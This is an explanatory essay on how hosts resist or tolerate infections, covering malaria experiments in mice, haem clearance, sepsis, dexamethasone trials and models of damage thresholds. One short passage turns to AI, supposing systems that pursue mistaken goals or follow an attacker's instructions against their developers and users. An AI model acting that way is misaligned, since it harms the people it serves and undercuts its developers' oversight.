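# Tolerance and resistance in host defence, and damage limitation for AI

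## What is the difference between resisting an infection and tolerating it?

A host, the animal or plant that a pathogen infects, can defend its health by resisting the infection or by tolerating it. Resistance lowers the pathogen burden, which is the number or density of pathogens in the host. For example, mucus keeps microbes out, and immune cells kill many of those that get in. Tolerance lowers the harm that the infection does to the host, which biologists call virulence, without lowering the burden. A host can do this by repairing tissue quickly or neutralising the poisons that microbes release.

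Two species of monkey illustrate the difference between resistance and tolerance. Simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, multiplies readily in macaques, which are not its natural hosts, and they develop AIDS. The virus also reaches high levels in sooty mangabeys, which have a long history with it, but they stay healthy. The amount of virus in the blood is therefore a poor guide to which monkey will die. Råberg (2014), in *How to Live with the Enemy*, interprets the mangabeys as having overcome the threat by evolving tolerance rather than resistance.

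Medzhitov, Schneider and Soares (2012), in *Disease Tolerance as a Defense Strategy*, place a third defence, avoidance, before resistance and tolerance. Avoidance is behaviour that keeps the host from meeting the pathogen. People keep away from rotting flesh because the chemicals its bacteria give off smell foul, and bullfrog tadpoles use chemical cues to detect and avoid infected tadpoles. Resistance begins after exposure and includes both stopping the pathogen from establishing itself and holding its numbers down afterwards. The glossary in *Amphibian infection tolerance to chytridiomycosis* (2023) calls the first qualitative resistance and the second quantitative resistance.

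The word "tolerance" is confusing because immunologists already used it to mean the immune system's failure to attack the body's own tissue. The two meanings overlap a little, since an immune system that leaves healthy tissue alone also spares it some damage, but a host with flawless immunological tolerance can still die of a light infection. Vidal, Montes-Cobos and colleagues (2026), in *The different meanings of tolerating the gut microbiome*, distinguish another sense, endotoxin tolerance, in which immune cells that have already been exposed to a certain bacterial molecule respond to it with less inflammation the next time. Cattle researchers call some African breeds tolerant of trypanosomes, a group of blood parasites, based on how well the animals do overall, regardless of how many parasites they carry. Read, Graham and Råberg (2008), in *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents*, described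 the result as "semantic chaos" but kept the word, mostly because botanists had long ago given it an exact, numerical meaning.

### From cereal rust to mice

Botanists came to the distinction between resistance and tolerance by studying rusts, the fungal diseases that spoil cereal crops. Read and colleagues trace it to the late 1800s and cite Nathan Cobb, who wrote on wheat rust in *The Agricultural Gazette of New South Wales* in 1894. In 1958 Caldwell, Schafer, Compton and Patterson published a short paper in *Science*, *Tolerance to cereal leaf rusts*, which later authors treat as the modern starting point. In Vidal and colleagues' account, two varieties of oats, Benton and Clinton 59, carried equivalent amounts of fungus, but Clinton 59 suffered more structural damage and lost more of its yield.

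Crop scientists kept working with the idea. *Tolerance and resistance to plant disease* (Politowski and Browning, 1978) compared tolerant and resistant oats at Iowa State University, and the Quaker Oats Company paid for part of the work. By the 1990s, plant biologists defined and measured tolerance as the slope of a line.

For most of this time, researchers who studied animal disease took little notice of tolerance. Read and colleagues suggest that this may be because the mechanisms that kill parasites are easier to observe than those that limit damage, and more likely to differ genetically between hosts. Researchers tended to measure either the number of parasites, which reflects only resistance, or the general health of infected animals, which mixes resistance and tolerance together. Some evidence did hint at tolerance. People with α⁺-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, have about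 as many malaria parasites in their blood as other people do, but at high burdens they become less anaemic and fewer of them die. However, nobody had formally separated inherited differences in tolerance from those in resistance in any animal until a group in Edinburgh did so using the botanists' statistical methods, and published the result in 2007.

### The slope and the intercept

The botanists' definition starts from a graph. Put pathogen burden on the horizontal axis and health on the vertical one, and plot a number of infected hosts of the same type. Health usually falls as burden rises. If it falls in a straight line, then

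health when infected = health when uninfected − (slope × burden)

and the slope is the measure of tolerance. A shallow slope means high tolerance, because each additional pathogen costs little, and a slope of zero means complete tolerance. Resistance appears on the same graph as a position along the horizontal axis: resistant hosts sit further to the left. The point where the line meets the vertical axis, the intercept, is health in the absence of infection. Biologists call it general vigour.

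Little, Shuker and colleagues (2010), in *The Coevolution of Virulence*, write the same equation in terms of evolutionary fitness and stress that the host and pathogen both affect each part of it. A pathogen can multiply faster, which raises the burden, or make a more harmful toxin, which steepens the slope. Tolerance is only the host's contribution to the slope. To isolate it, a researcher has to infect different types of host with the same pathogen and see whether the slopes differ.

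Some invented numbers make the point of all this clearer. Take three strains of mice and score their health out of 100.

| Strain | Health when uninfected | Burden | Slope | Health when infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep-slope strain | 100 | 20 | 2 | 60 |
| High-burden strain | 100 | 40 | 1 | 60 |
| Frail strain | 80 | 20 | 1 | 60 |

All three strains end up at 60. The steep-slope and high-burden strains have each lost 40 points to the infection, but a treatment that helps one may not help the other. A drug that holds the burden down to 20 parasites halves the loss in the high-burden strain but does nothing for the steep-slope strain, which had only 20. A treatment that reduces the damage to one point per parasite halves the loss in the steep-slope strain but does nothing for the high-burden strain, which already loses only one point per parasite. Neither treatment helps the frail strain,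 which had half of its shortfall before it was infected.

If the drug killed ten parasites in every mouse, rather than capping them all at the same burden, it would save 20 points in the steep-slope strain but only 10 in the high-burden strain, because each parasite does twice as much damage to a steep-slope mouse. Killing a given number of parasites therefore helps a host most when it tolerates them poorly. By the same reasoning, tolerance helps most when a host resists poorly, and Råberg notes that a completely resistant host gains nothing from also being tolerant.

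The graph describes hosts that are already infected. For a whole population, or for one host over its life, the chance of catching the disease matters too. Roy and Kirchner, in *Evolutionary dynamics of pathogen resistance and tolerance* (2000), compared the two defences with an equation of this form:

average loss = lifetime risk of infection × loss when infected

If half of all hosts catch a disease during their lives and each of them loses 40 points of health, the average loss across all hosts is 20 points. Halving either the risk of infection or the loss per case reduces that average to 10, but halving the risk also leaves fewer infected hosts to pass the disease on.

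The two equations separate resistance from tolerance slightly differently. "Loss when infected" is slope times burden, so a host that catches a disease as often as its neighbours but clears the pathogen sooner loses less per case. Someone with only the second equation might attribute this to tolerance, but it is resistance, because the burden fell. Writing the average loss as risk × burden × slope removes the ambiguity, because avoidance reduces the risk, resistance reduces both the risk and the burden, and tolerance reduces the slope.

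### Why one measurement is not enough

Neither a pathogen count nor a measure of health is therefore enough by itself to identify which defence has failed. In the table above, all three strains have the same health after infection. The steep-slope strain and the frail strain also have the same pathogen burden, although they are in poor health for unrelated reasons.

Fish breeders often use deaths after infection to measure disease resistance, but Doeschl-Wilson, Villanueva and Kyriazakis (2012), in *The first step toward genetic selection for host tolerance to infectious pathogens*, point out that a fish may die because it could not control the pathogen or because a modest number of pathogens did it great damage. Kause and Ødegård (2012), in *The genetic analysis of tolerance to infections*, add that a survivor may never have been exposed to the pathogen. Livestock researchers also use "resilience"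 to mean an animal's ability to stay productive while infected, but they seldom count the pathogens, so this measure also does not separate resistance from tolerance.

Counting bacteria as well as deaths helps distinguish a failure of resistance from a failure of tolerance. In 2008, Ayres and Schneider screened 1,000 mutant lines of fruit flies and found 18 that were more likely to die when infected with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Twelve of these lines had more bacteria than normal, which suggests broken resistance. The other six died faster even though their bacterial counts were ordinary, so the fault was probably in their tolerance.

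Even well-studied defences can be reclassified. Read and colleagues called the sickle-cell trait a classical resistance factor, saying that it reduces the density of malaria parasites. Four years later, Medzhitov and colleagues cited mouse experiments in which sickle haemoglobin protected against malaria by increasing tolerance. Both may be right, because one gene can affect both resistance and tolerance. Finding out how much it contributes to each requires both parasite counts and measures of health.

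Comparisons of infected animals also need to account for general vigour, because a strain that was sickly before infection will look like a poor defender. Doeschl-Wilson and colleagues simulated families of animals that had the same average tolerance but whose members differed in vigour. When they fitted lines to the raw data, the families appeared to differ in tolerance, and in some cases health even appeared to improve as burden rose. Subtracting each animal's uninfected performance largely corrected this. Little and colleagues warn against then discarding the intercept, which represents uninfected performance, since a defence may reduce an animal's health even when there is no infection.

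Researchers also have to measure burden as the number of pathogens inside each host, rather than the dose they gave. Resistant animals soon reduce the same dose to a smaller burden, so in a comparison by dose their good health will look like tolerance. Timing matters too, because two animals with equal burdens may be at different stages of infection, one sickening and the other recovering. The relationship between burden and health may also be curved. If the curves for two types of host cross, the type that is more tolerant at low burdens is less tolerant at high ones, and a single figure for tolerance would not show this.

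### The mouse experiment of 2007

In *Disentangling genetic variation for resistance and tolerance to infectious diseases in animals*, Råberg, Sim and Read (2007) designed their experiment to avoid most of these difficulties. They used 152 mice from five inbred strains, with 29 to 32 mice per strain. Members of an inbred strain are close to genetically identical, so studying thirty of them is like observing one genotype at thirty different parasite burdens. The researchers infected each mouse with one of three clones of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a malaria parasite of rodents, or left it uninfected. They chose clones that reach different densities in the blood, to spread the mice out along the horizontal axis.

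Every infected mouse received 100,000 parasites. The researchers weighed the mice and took blood before the infection and then daily from day 5 to day 15. They measured burden as the peak density of parasites, which came around day 8. They measured health as the lowest red blood cell density and the lowest body weight that each mouse reached. Red blood cell density usually reached its lowest point two or three days after the parasite peak, and weight a little sooner. Anaemia is a main cause of death in malaria, and both health measures predict whether a mouse will die.

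The strains differed in peak density, and so in resistance, as expected from earlier work. The new finding was that the slopes also differed, meaning that some strains lost more red blood cells and more weight than others for the same rise in parasite density. If the slopes were really the same, differences this large would arise by chance in about two of every ten thousand experiments, for either measure. Differences in vigour do not explain the result, because the lines for red blood cells started at about the same level in every strain, and the analysis of weight accounted for differences in initial weight.

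A quarter of the infected mice died or had to be put down, which could have distorted the result, because if a mouse dies on day 11, researchers can't measure how low its blood count would have gone. Råberg and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the mice that had lived long enough to start recovering, 129 for red cells and 123 for weight, and then repeated it with all 152. The strains still differed in tolerance. They also differed when the researchers used the total number of parasites over six days around the peak instead of the peak density, and when they accounted for some parasite clones doing more damage per parasite than others. The finding that mice can inherit different degrees of tolerance to malaria seems secure.

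The paper's other result has drawn as much attention but is much less certain. Råberg and colleagues ranked the five strains by resistance and by tolerance, and one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. DBA mice were among the tolerant but poorly resistant strains, and C57 mice were the opposite. They concluded that "reduced tolerance is a cost of resistance and vice versa".

Five strains can be ranked in 120 different orders, and only one of those is a perfect reversal, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Still, five strains is a small sample. The reversal held for both anaemia and weight loss, but the two measures ranked the strains in the same order of tolerance, so they are not two independent confirmations. The researchers also deliberately chose some strains that were relatively resistant and some that were not, so the result is weak evidence of how resistance and tolerance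 are related in mice generally.

Measurement error can also create a false trade-off between resistance and tolerance. Balard, Jarquín‐Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *Coupling between tolerance and resistance for two related Eimeria parasite species*, explain that both measures depend on burden: resistance is the inverse of burden, and the tolerance slope is roughly harm divided by burden. Suppose two strains each carry 40 parasites and lose 40 points of health. If a counting error gives one of them a burden of 20, it will seem more resistant but less tolerant, with an apparent slope of 2 instead of 1. The Edinburgh group reduced this problem by fitting slopes across many mice, including uninfected ones, but they still used the same peak densities in both rankings.

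A correlation across strains also doesn't establish that strengthening one defence weakens the other, because inbred strains differ in many genes at once. Råberg and colleagues suggested a plausible mechanism, in which a more aggressive immune attack kills more parasites but also injures more of the host's own tissue. They said, however, that the basis of the differences in tolerance was still unknown.

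Later work suggests that the pattern depends on the host and the pathogen. Balard and colleagues infected eight groups of mice with two closely related gut parasites. With *Eimeria falciformis*, the more resistant groups were again less tolerant, and the correlation was almost perfect (−0.95). With *Eimeria ferrisi*, the correlation was zero. This contrast is uncertain because only six to eight mice per group received *E. falciformis*, and a direct statistical test did not find that the relation between resistance and tolerance differed between the two parasites. Results also vary among other hosts. The relation is negative in salmon and sea trout infected with a fluke, but positive in fruit flies infected with one bacterium. Families of monarch butterflies differ in resistance to a parasite but are equally tolerant of it. Kause and Ødegård reviewed work on animals and plants and judged the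 genetic correlation between the two defences to be weak.

The mouse experiment is therefore good evidence that resistance and tolerance are separate traits that can vary independently, but it is weak evidence for a general law that more of one means less of the other. It also supports the more modest claim in *Decomposing health* (Råberg, Graham and Read, 2009) that the hosts best at controlling their parasites are not necessarily the healthiest.

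A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. An AI system misbehaves when it acts against the legitimate intentions of its developer or user, whether because it has a mistaken goal, is reckless, or is following an attacker's instructions. The total harm depends on how much misbehaviour there is and how much damage each instance does. Should safety work try to reduce the amount of misbehaviour, the damage per instance, or both?

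## How does a body limit damage, and which organs cannot bear it?

Whether it makes sense to reduce the damage per instance depends on the ways available to do it and what is at risk. Biologists can answer both questions in some detail for infections.

### Clearing away haem

Malaria is the best-studied case. The parasites multiply inside red blood cells and burst them on the way out. *Metabolic profiling during malaria reveals the role of the aryl hydrocarbon receptor* describes infected mice whose red cell count fell to a tenth of normal. The burst cells spill haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein, into the blood plasma, where it oxidises and releases haem, its iron-containing part. Haem is safe while bound to haemoglobin, but free haem drives chemical reactions that can injure the brain, liver and kidneys.

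The body's main protection is haem oxygenase-1 (HO-1), an enzyme that cells make in large amounts under oxidative stress. HO-1 splits haem into iron, carbon monoxide and a green pigment called biliverdin. Free iron is also dangerous, so cells store it in a protein called ferritin. *Heme Burden and Ensuing Mechanisms That Protect the Kidney* reviews experiments in which mice needed both HO-1 and ferritin in their kidney tubules to tolerate malaria. The carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin still loose in the plasma and stops it from releasing more haem. In the mice that lost nine-tenths of their red cells, plasma haem stayed constant for most of the acute infection, while levels of its breakdown products rose.

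Breaking down haem can save a mouse with malaria without reducing the number of parasites. *Heme oxygenase-1 in protozoan infections* describes a 2007 study by Pamplona and colleagues, who used a parasite that often causes cerebral malaria, the form that attacks the brain, in one strain of mice but seldom in another. The vulnerable strain made little heme oxygenase-1 (HO-1), the enzyme that breaks down haem, while the hardy strain made a lot. *Genetics of Malaria Inflammatory Responses* reports that deleting the HO-1 gene made hardy mice vulnerable, and that extra HO-1 or a dose of carbon monoxide protected them again, all without changing parasite numbers. *Heme oxygenase-1 affords protection against noncerebral forms of severe malaria* (2009) extended the finding to mice that die of liver failure. None of these mice died when they were given the antioxidant drug N-acetylcysteine after infection,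 although it did not change their parasite burden.

HO-1 became a standard example of tolerance, but the next step in the pathway contributes to resistance, because it makes a waste product that lowers the pathogen burden. In this step, another enzyme turns biliverdin into bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. In *A metabolite-based resistance mechanism against malaria*, Figueiredo, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) infected mice that lacked this enzyme with a malaria parasite that normal mice survive. All of them died within ten days, with about ten times as many infected red cells as normal mice. High doses of bilirubin prevented these deaths. Malaria parasites feed on haemoglobin, so they too have to deal with haem, which they do by packing it into inert crystals. Bilirubin interferes with the crystals, and this seems to be one of several ways it harms the parasite. Miguel Soares,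 the corresponding author, had helped to make the case for HO-1 as tolerance in 2012.

The earlier experiments raised HO-1, and so presumably bilirubin, but showed no fall in parasite numbers, and the reason is not obvious. The results with N-acetylcysteine and carbon monoxide are the firmer evidence for tolerance, because both protected mice and neither turns into bilirubin.

Evidence from people on HO-1 is mixed. *Targeting circulating labile heme as a defense strategy against malaria* cites two clinical studies that found people with gene variants that raise HO-1 were more susceptible to malaria. It cites another that found children with different HO-1-raising variants were less likely to develop cerebral malaria. The paper suggests that HO-1 has opposite effects at different stages of the infection. In mice, HO-1 reduces the inflammation that would otherwise attack parasites in the liver,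 where they grow before they enter the blood.

### Toxins, stress and repair

Haem comes from the host's own cells, but pathogens also make poisons, and antibodies can neutralise these without attacking the microbes themselves. The tetanus vaccine, for example, prepares the immune system to recognise the toxin rather than the bacterium. Medzhitov and colleagues count such protection as tolerance, even though the immune system provides it.

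Bacterial poisons can kill a host even when there is no live infection to resist. Akyaw, Paulo and colleagues (2025), in *Pathogen-induced damage in Drosophila*, fed fruit flies heat-killed *Pseudomonas entomophila*, a bacterium that attacks the gut, for three days. By day 12 only 55% of the females and 15% of the males were alive. Dead bacteria of several less dangerous kinds did not shorten the flies' lives, and neither did dead *P. entomophila* with a mutation that disables its virulence, so the deaths were not just a reaction to eating bacteria. Since dead bacteria cannot multiply, the flies that survived must have done so mainly through tolerance. They relied partly on one of their main immune signalling pathways, but not on the bacteria-killing molecules it controls.

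Cells have internal defences against the conditions that an infection creates. Heat makes proteins lose their shape, so cells make other proteins that refold or destroy the misshapen ones. A build-up of oxidising chemicals triggers a separate response through the protein Nrf2, which turns on dozens of genes whose products remove the chemicals, clear away damaged proteins and repair DNA. These responses protect against many causes of damage, including infection. Nematode worms, for example, tolerate one bacterial infection better because they can respond to misfolded proteins. Medzhitov and colleagues conjecture that fever is useful partly because it triggers the heat response in tissues that are about to come under attack.

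Other defences work at the level of the whole body. In sepsis, a runaway response to infection causes organs to fail, and the body needs a great deal of energy. Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Current understanding and advances regarding the adipose-immune-metabolic axis in disease tolerance*, argue that the body burns fat first to spare muscle, because it can easily rebuild fat but not muscle. This muscle includes the diaphragm, and patients whose diaphragm wastes away may be unable to breathe without a ventilator. They also note that people who survive sepsis do not always have fewer pathogens than those who die, but consistently have better-preserved organs. Most of the detailed evidence on mechanisms comes from rodents, which have proportionally more heat-producing brown fat than people, so the details may differ in patients.

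The body can repair damage or replace what it has lost. *Linking functional and molecular mechanisms of host resilience to malaria infection* followed 80 mice from eight strains through the first wave of malaria. As the parasites multiplied, the mice lost red cells. In the hardier strains, the parasites then declined, new red cells replaced the lost ones, and the mice roughly regained their original condition. In the other strains, the damage tended to be beyond repair. Replacement helps only if it supplies what is missing. Making red cells faster is valuable in malaria but useless in cholera, which kills by draining the body of water and salts.

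### Why these defences are not always on

A body that kept all of these defences running permanently would function less well all the time. Medzhitov and colleagues point out that stress responses interfere with a cell's normal work. For instance, a cell coping with misfolded proteins makes fewer new ones, including those the tissue needs. In an extreme case, a hibernating ground squirrel can survive a body temperature of −2.9°C but can do almost nothing else in the meantime. Some defences, such as repair, also cannot start until damage has occurred.

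Too strong a protective response also does harm. Excessive repair produces fibrosis (scar tissue build-up). *Heme oxygenase-1 and malaria pathogenesis* warns that too much HO-1 hampers the release of granulocytes, white blood cells that kill bacteria. A patient who is coping well with malaria may then be less able to fight off a later bacterial infection. Experiments in mice found this kind of conflict between tolerating malaria and resisting *Salmonella*.

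A mild stress can switch on the body's defences before a severe one arrives, which biologists call preconditioning. Small doses of lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the outer coat of some bacteria, can protect an animal from a dose that would otherwise kill it. However, preparing for one infection can make another worse. Flies that eat less tolerate *Salmonella* better but resist *Listeria* less well. Bacterial pneumonia is especially dangerous after influenza, usually explained as the result of weakened immunity. Medzhitov and colleagues suggest that the adjustments the body makes to tolerate influenza may also be unsuited to tolerating the bacteria.

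### Is the sickle-cell trait resistance or tolerance?

Preconditioning is central to the dispute over the sickle-cell trait. People with the trait have one normal and one sickle copy of a haemoglobin gene. They are usually healthy and are much less likely than others to develop severe malaria.

The case for resistance is that carriers of sickle cell trait have fewer malaria parasites. *Biochemical and immunological mechanisms by which sickle cell trait protects against malaria* reports that most human studies have found this among people ill with malaria. These studies may even understate the resistance. If carriers were only more tolerant, they would need more parasites than other people to fall ill, so carriers who did fall ill should have higher counts than other patients, rather than the lower counts most studies found.

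The case for tolerance comes mainly from mice with sickle haemoglobin, which releases a little haem into the plasma even without infection. This mild stress keeps HO-1 raised, so the mice are ready to break down the haem released when malaria bursts their red cells. They were protected from cerebral malaria however many parasites they had. There are signs of something similar in people. Ademolue, Amodu and Awandare (2017), in *Sickle cell trait is associated with controlled levels of haem*, compared young children during malaria and after recovery. Haem rose significantly during malaria in children with ordinary haemoglobin but remained under control in carriers of the sickle cell trait. This fits the tolerance explanation but does not establish it, because children with fewer parasites would also have fewer burst cells and less haem to clear.

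The trait most likely provides both, but these results do not show how much each contributes in people. The bilirubin discovery also suggests that a single leak of haem may produce both effects, because HO-1 removes the haem and the resulting bilirubin holds back the parasites.

### Treatments that limit damage

Doctors already use treatments that work by tolerance. Cholera toxin makes the gut secrete water and salts, and the patient can die of dehydration within hours. Oral rehydration replaces the lost fluid with a drink of water, salts and sugar. The sugar matters because the gut absorbs glucose and sodium together, by a route that the toxin leaves intact, and water follows them. The drink does not kill the bacteria, but it keeps the patient alive until the infection passes. Dilip Mahalanabis and colleagues used it in a camp for Bangladeshi refugees in 1971, when there was not enough intravenous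 fluid for everyone. They reported that under 4% of their patients died, whereas death rates in the epidemic had been as high as 30%. This was not a controlled trial, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

In COVID-19, much of the late lung damage comes from the patient's own inflammation, which dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, suppresses. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reports the results of the RECOVERY trial, which tested the drug in British hospitals in 2020. The trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to receive 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to receive usual care alone. Patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, but this is unlikely to have biased a count of deaths. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The effect depended heavily on how much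 help patients needed to breathe when they entered the trial.

| Breathing support at the start | Deaths within 28 days, dexamethasone | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A natural explanation is that patients who are breathing well still need their immune response to control the virus, while in patients on ventilators the response has become more dangerous than the virus. Consistent with this, RECOVERY reported in 2023 that a higher dose of the steroid increased deaths among patients who needed little or no oxygen. Of those given the higher dose, 19% died,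 compared with 12% of those given usual care, which for most included the ordinary dose.

The trial did not track how the amount of virus in each patient changed, so it can't strictly separate tolerance from resistance. But a drug that suppresses immunity is unlikely to have saved patients by clearing the virus faster.

### A programme that protects the young and harms the old

RECOVERY found that a treatment that limits damage at one stage of a disease may be useless or harmful at another. The host's age can matter as much. In *Disease tolerance and infection pathogenesis age-related tradeoffs in mice*, Sanchez, McCarville and colleagues (2026) gave mice sepsis by injecting them with a mixture of *Escherichia coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*. Some mice were 12 weeks old, equivalent to people in their twenties, and others were 75 weeks old, equivalent to people of about 56 to 69. At both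 ages, a dose of about 100 million bacteria killed half of the mice. Pathogen burdens were similar in young and old mice, and in mice that lived and mice that died, so differences in resistance could not explain which mice survived.

The same share of mice died at each age, but their organs changed in different ways. In dying young mice the heart swelled and showed signs of injury, while in dying old mice the heart shrank and the kidneys were in worse condition. Among the old mice, only the survivors' hearts grew. Young survivors never looked ill, while old survivors sickened and then recovered within a day or two.

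The researchers traced part of this difference to two genes. *Foxo1* was unusually active in the hearts of young survivors. It switches on *Trim63*, which makes a protein that marks other muscle proteins for destruction. When the researchers deleted *Foxo1* from the heart muscle of young mice, or blocked it with a drug, more of the mice died from a dose that would normally have killed about one in ten. Their hearts swelled, but they had no more bacteria than before, so they had lost tolerance. Young mice without *Trim63* also died more often. In old mice, removing or blocking either gene also enlarged the heart, but it made the mice more likely to live.

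One possible explanation is that breaking down muscle protein keeps a young heart from swelling dangerously but makes an old one waste away. Sanchez and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They have not established whether changes in heart size cause death or only accompany it, and they did not test whether boosting *Foxo1* would help the young and harm the old. The reversal itself is well supported, since gene deletion and drugs both produced it. It also has a plausible evolutionary explanation, because natural selection favours genes that help young animals breed, even if those genes do harm later in life. The reversal means that a drug to improve tolerance could save one patient and kill another with the same infection and the same number of bacteria.

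### What determines how much damage an organ can take

Organs also differ in how much damage they can take before they stop working. Medzhitov and colleagues call this limit an organ's tolerance capacity and identify four factors that determine it.

One factor is how easily the tissue is damaged. Most cells can survive a shortage of oxygen for a while by releasing energy without it. Nerve cells and heart muscle cells depend mainly on oxygen, so they are damaged sooner. Which tissues are most vulnerable also depends on the type of injury. Tissues whose cells divide rapidly, such as the lining of the gut, are more sensitive than others to DNA damage.

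How much damage an organ can bear also depends on how well it repairs itself, and tissues that renew themselves more often usually repair themselves better. The gut lining replaces its cells every few days, so it recovers quickly even from injuries it is sensitive to. Many nerve cells have to last a lifetime, and when they or heart muscle cells die, the loss can be permanent.

A tissue can also survive the loss of some of its cells if the others can do the same job, which biologists call functional autonomy. Each liver cell or red blood cell works largely on its own, so if a tenth of them are lost, the rest keep working. But a nerve cell works as part of a circuit, and its neighbours cannot take over its connections. Counting dead cells is therefore a poor way to compare damage to the liver with damage to the brain.

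The same amount of damage does more harm in some parts of the body than in others. Many skin infections are minor, but pneumonia is often fatal because the body cannot go long without oxygen. The cells that line blood vessels are also vulnerable. Ebola virus infects and kills them. The vessels then leak, clots block the smallest ones, and tissues far from the original injury die for lack of blood. The same virus apparently causes no bleeding in the fruit bat thought to be its natural host.

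The liver and the skin do well on most of these counts, and the brain and the heart do badly. But even a high tolerance capacity is limited. Liver failure killed the mice in the N-acetylcysteine experiment, even though the liver is among the organs that tolerate damage best. Spare cells don't help if the damage reaches most of them at once.

The body protects its least tolerant organs mainly by keeping harm away from them. The skull encloses the brain, and the ribs surround the heart and lungs. The blood–brain barrier, a tightly sealed layer of cells in the walls of the brain's blood vessels, keeps out most microbes and many toxins. Protecting the brain in this way is closer to resistance than to tolerance.

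Some organs need protection from the immune system too. The brain, the inside of the eye, the placenta and the gonads do not permit the kinds of immune response that destroy tissue. They rely on gentler defences, such as certain antibodies and small proteins that kill microbes directly. The barriers around these organs are living tissue and can fail. In mice with cerebral malaria, the blood–brain barrier starts to break down, and HO-1 and carbon monoxide help partly by reducing this breakdown.

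### The threshold between recovery and death

The tolerance slope describes health as falling steadily as pathogens increase, but whether a host lives or dies is often decided more abruptly. *Stochastic variation in the initial phase of bacterial infection* reports experiments on fruit flies of the same genotype, sex and age, raised in the same conditions. With some bacteria, a fraction of the flies died with a high burden, while the rest lived on indefinitely with a low, steady one. A fly's survival depended on whether it controlled the infection before the bacteria reached a critical density.

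Duneau, Lafont and colleagues (2025), in *A within-host infection model to explore tolerance and resistance*, built a mathematical model that can reproduce this split. It tracks the pathogen burden (x), the level of immune defence (y) and the accumulated damage (z):

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) − δxy

rate of change of y = F(x) × G(y, z) − φy

rate of change of z = ωx + ηy − ξz

In the first equation, pathogens multiply until they run out of room, and the defences kill them with efficiency δ. In the second, the host makes more defences when there are more pathogens (F), but fewer when it already has plenty or is badly damaged (G), and existing defences decay at rate φ. In the third, pathogens and defences both cause damage, at rates ω and η, and the host repairs a fixed fraction, ξ, of its damage per unit of time. If the damage, z, passes a threshold, the host dies.

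The third equation shows how repair can decide whether a host survives. Damage stops rising when repair matches new damage, at z = (ωx + ηy) ÷ ξ. Suppose that pathogens and defences together do 8 points of damage a day, and that 100 points are fatal. A host that repairs 10% of its damage each day levels off at 80 points and lives, but one that repairs only 7% dies because its damage would level off at about 114.

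In the full model, x and y change, which makes the threshold more dangerous. Damage reduces the production of defences, weaker defences let the pathogens multiply, and more pathogens do more damage. Duneau and colleagues simulated a host with moderate defences, and the infection settled at a low level that the host could live with. When they repeated the simulation with the same host, pathogen and dose, but first gave the host a slight wound equal to 0.3% of the fatal amount of damage, the host died. A host with much stronger defences cleared the infection even with a wound more than thirty times as large, and a host with weak defences died without any wound. A small difference in damage therefore decides the outcome only for hosts that are already close to the threshold.

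The same feedback means tolerance can produce resistance. A host that repairs itself faster keeps its defences working, so it may end up with fewer pathogens even though repair doesn't kill any of them.

To test the model, Duneau and colleagues measured the number of bacteria in flies at death. The model predicts that hosts with poor resistance die with more pathogens than usual, and that hosts with poor tolerance die with fewer. As predicted, flies that lacked important antibacterial proteins died with more, and flies that lacked catalase, an enzyme that breaks down a harmful oxidising chemical, died with fewer. These results support the model in general, but not every detail of its equations, which treat all damage as one kind and the rate of repair as constant.

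Judging an infection by the number of pathogens alone can also be misleading. In the model, the wounded host's burden stayed level for some time, as if the infection were under control, while damage slowly built up until the defences collapsed. Duneau's research page, *Within-host dynamics and disease outcomes*, suggests that real hosts may likewise reach a tipping point because they have carried a stable number of bacteria for too long. In the model, a temporary plateau can be distinguished from a lasting one because a larger initial dose raises only the temporary plateau. HIV resembles the temporary kind, in that the level at which the virus settles after the first weeks predicts how long an untreated patient will live.

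## What does tolerance do to the pathogen and to other hosts?

A tolerant host stays well without clearing an infection, so it can go on infecting others. If tolerance keeps infected hosts alive for longer, it may even expose their neighbours to more of the pathogen. Resistance, unlike tolerance, also protects a host's neighbours, because an animal that never catches a disease, or clears it quickly, infects fewer of them. These effects arise only where harm spreads from one host to another, so they apply to AI only if misbehaviour spreads in a similar way.

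### Why resistance stalls and tolerance spreads

Roy and Kirchner multiplied the lifetime risk of infection by the loss it causes, and used the same reasoning to follow each defence as it spreads through a population. As more hosts become resistant, the disease becomes rarer, so each host gains less by resisting it. If resistance has a drawback, such as fewer offspring, it eventually stops being worth having. Tolerance becomes more useful to each host as it spreads, because the disease becomes more common.

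In their worked example, infection halves a host's remaining life, 30% of hosts carry the disease at the start, and either defence costs 5% of a host's fitness. The results follow from one condition. While the disease holds steady, each infected host must infect one other, on average, before it dies:

transmission rate × share of hosts open to infection × length of infection = 1

The unit of time here is a normal lifespan. At the start, an infection lasts half a lifespan and 70% of hosts are open to infection, so the transmission rate is 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5), or about 2.86 per lifespan.

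If every host becomes completely tolerant, infected hosts live as long as healthy ones, so an infection lasts a whole lifespan instead of half of one. The equation then balances when 35% of hosts are uninfected and 65% are infected.

Complete resistance works differently, because resistant hosts cannot catch the disease. Infections still last half a lifespan, so 70% of hosts must still be open to infection, and the other 30% are either resistant or infected. Resistance spreads until its benefit falls to 5%, which equals its drawback. That happens when an unprotected host has a 10% chance of catching the disease during its life, since infection takes away half its remaining life. A lifetime risk of 10% corresponds to an infection rate of one-ninth per lifespan. Dividing this rate by 2.86 gives the share of hosts that carry the disease, about 4%, which leaves 26% resistant.

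| | At the start | Every host tolerant | Resistance stops spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts carrying the disease | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| Resistant hosts | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Lifetime risk for an unprotected host | 46% | 65% | 10% |
| Fitness an unprotected host loses to the disease | 23% | 33% | 5% |

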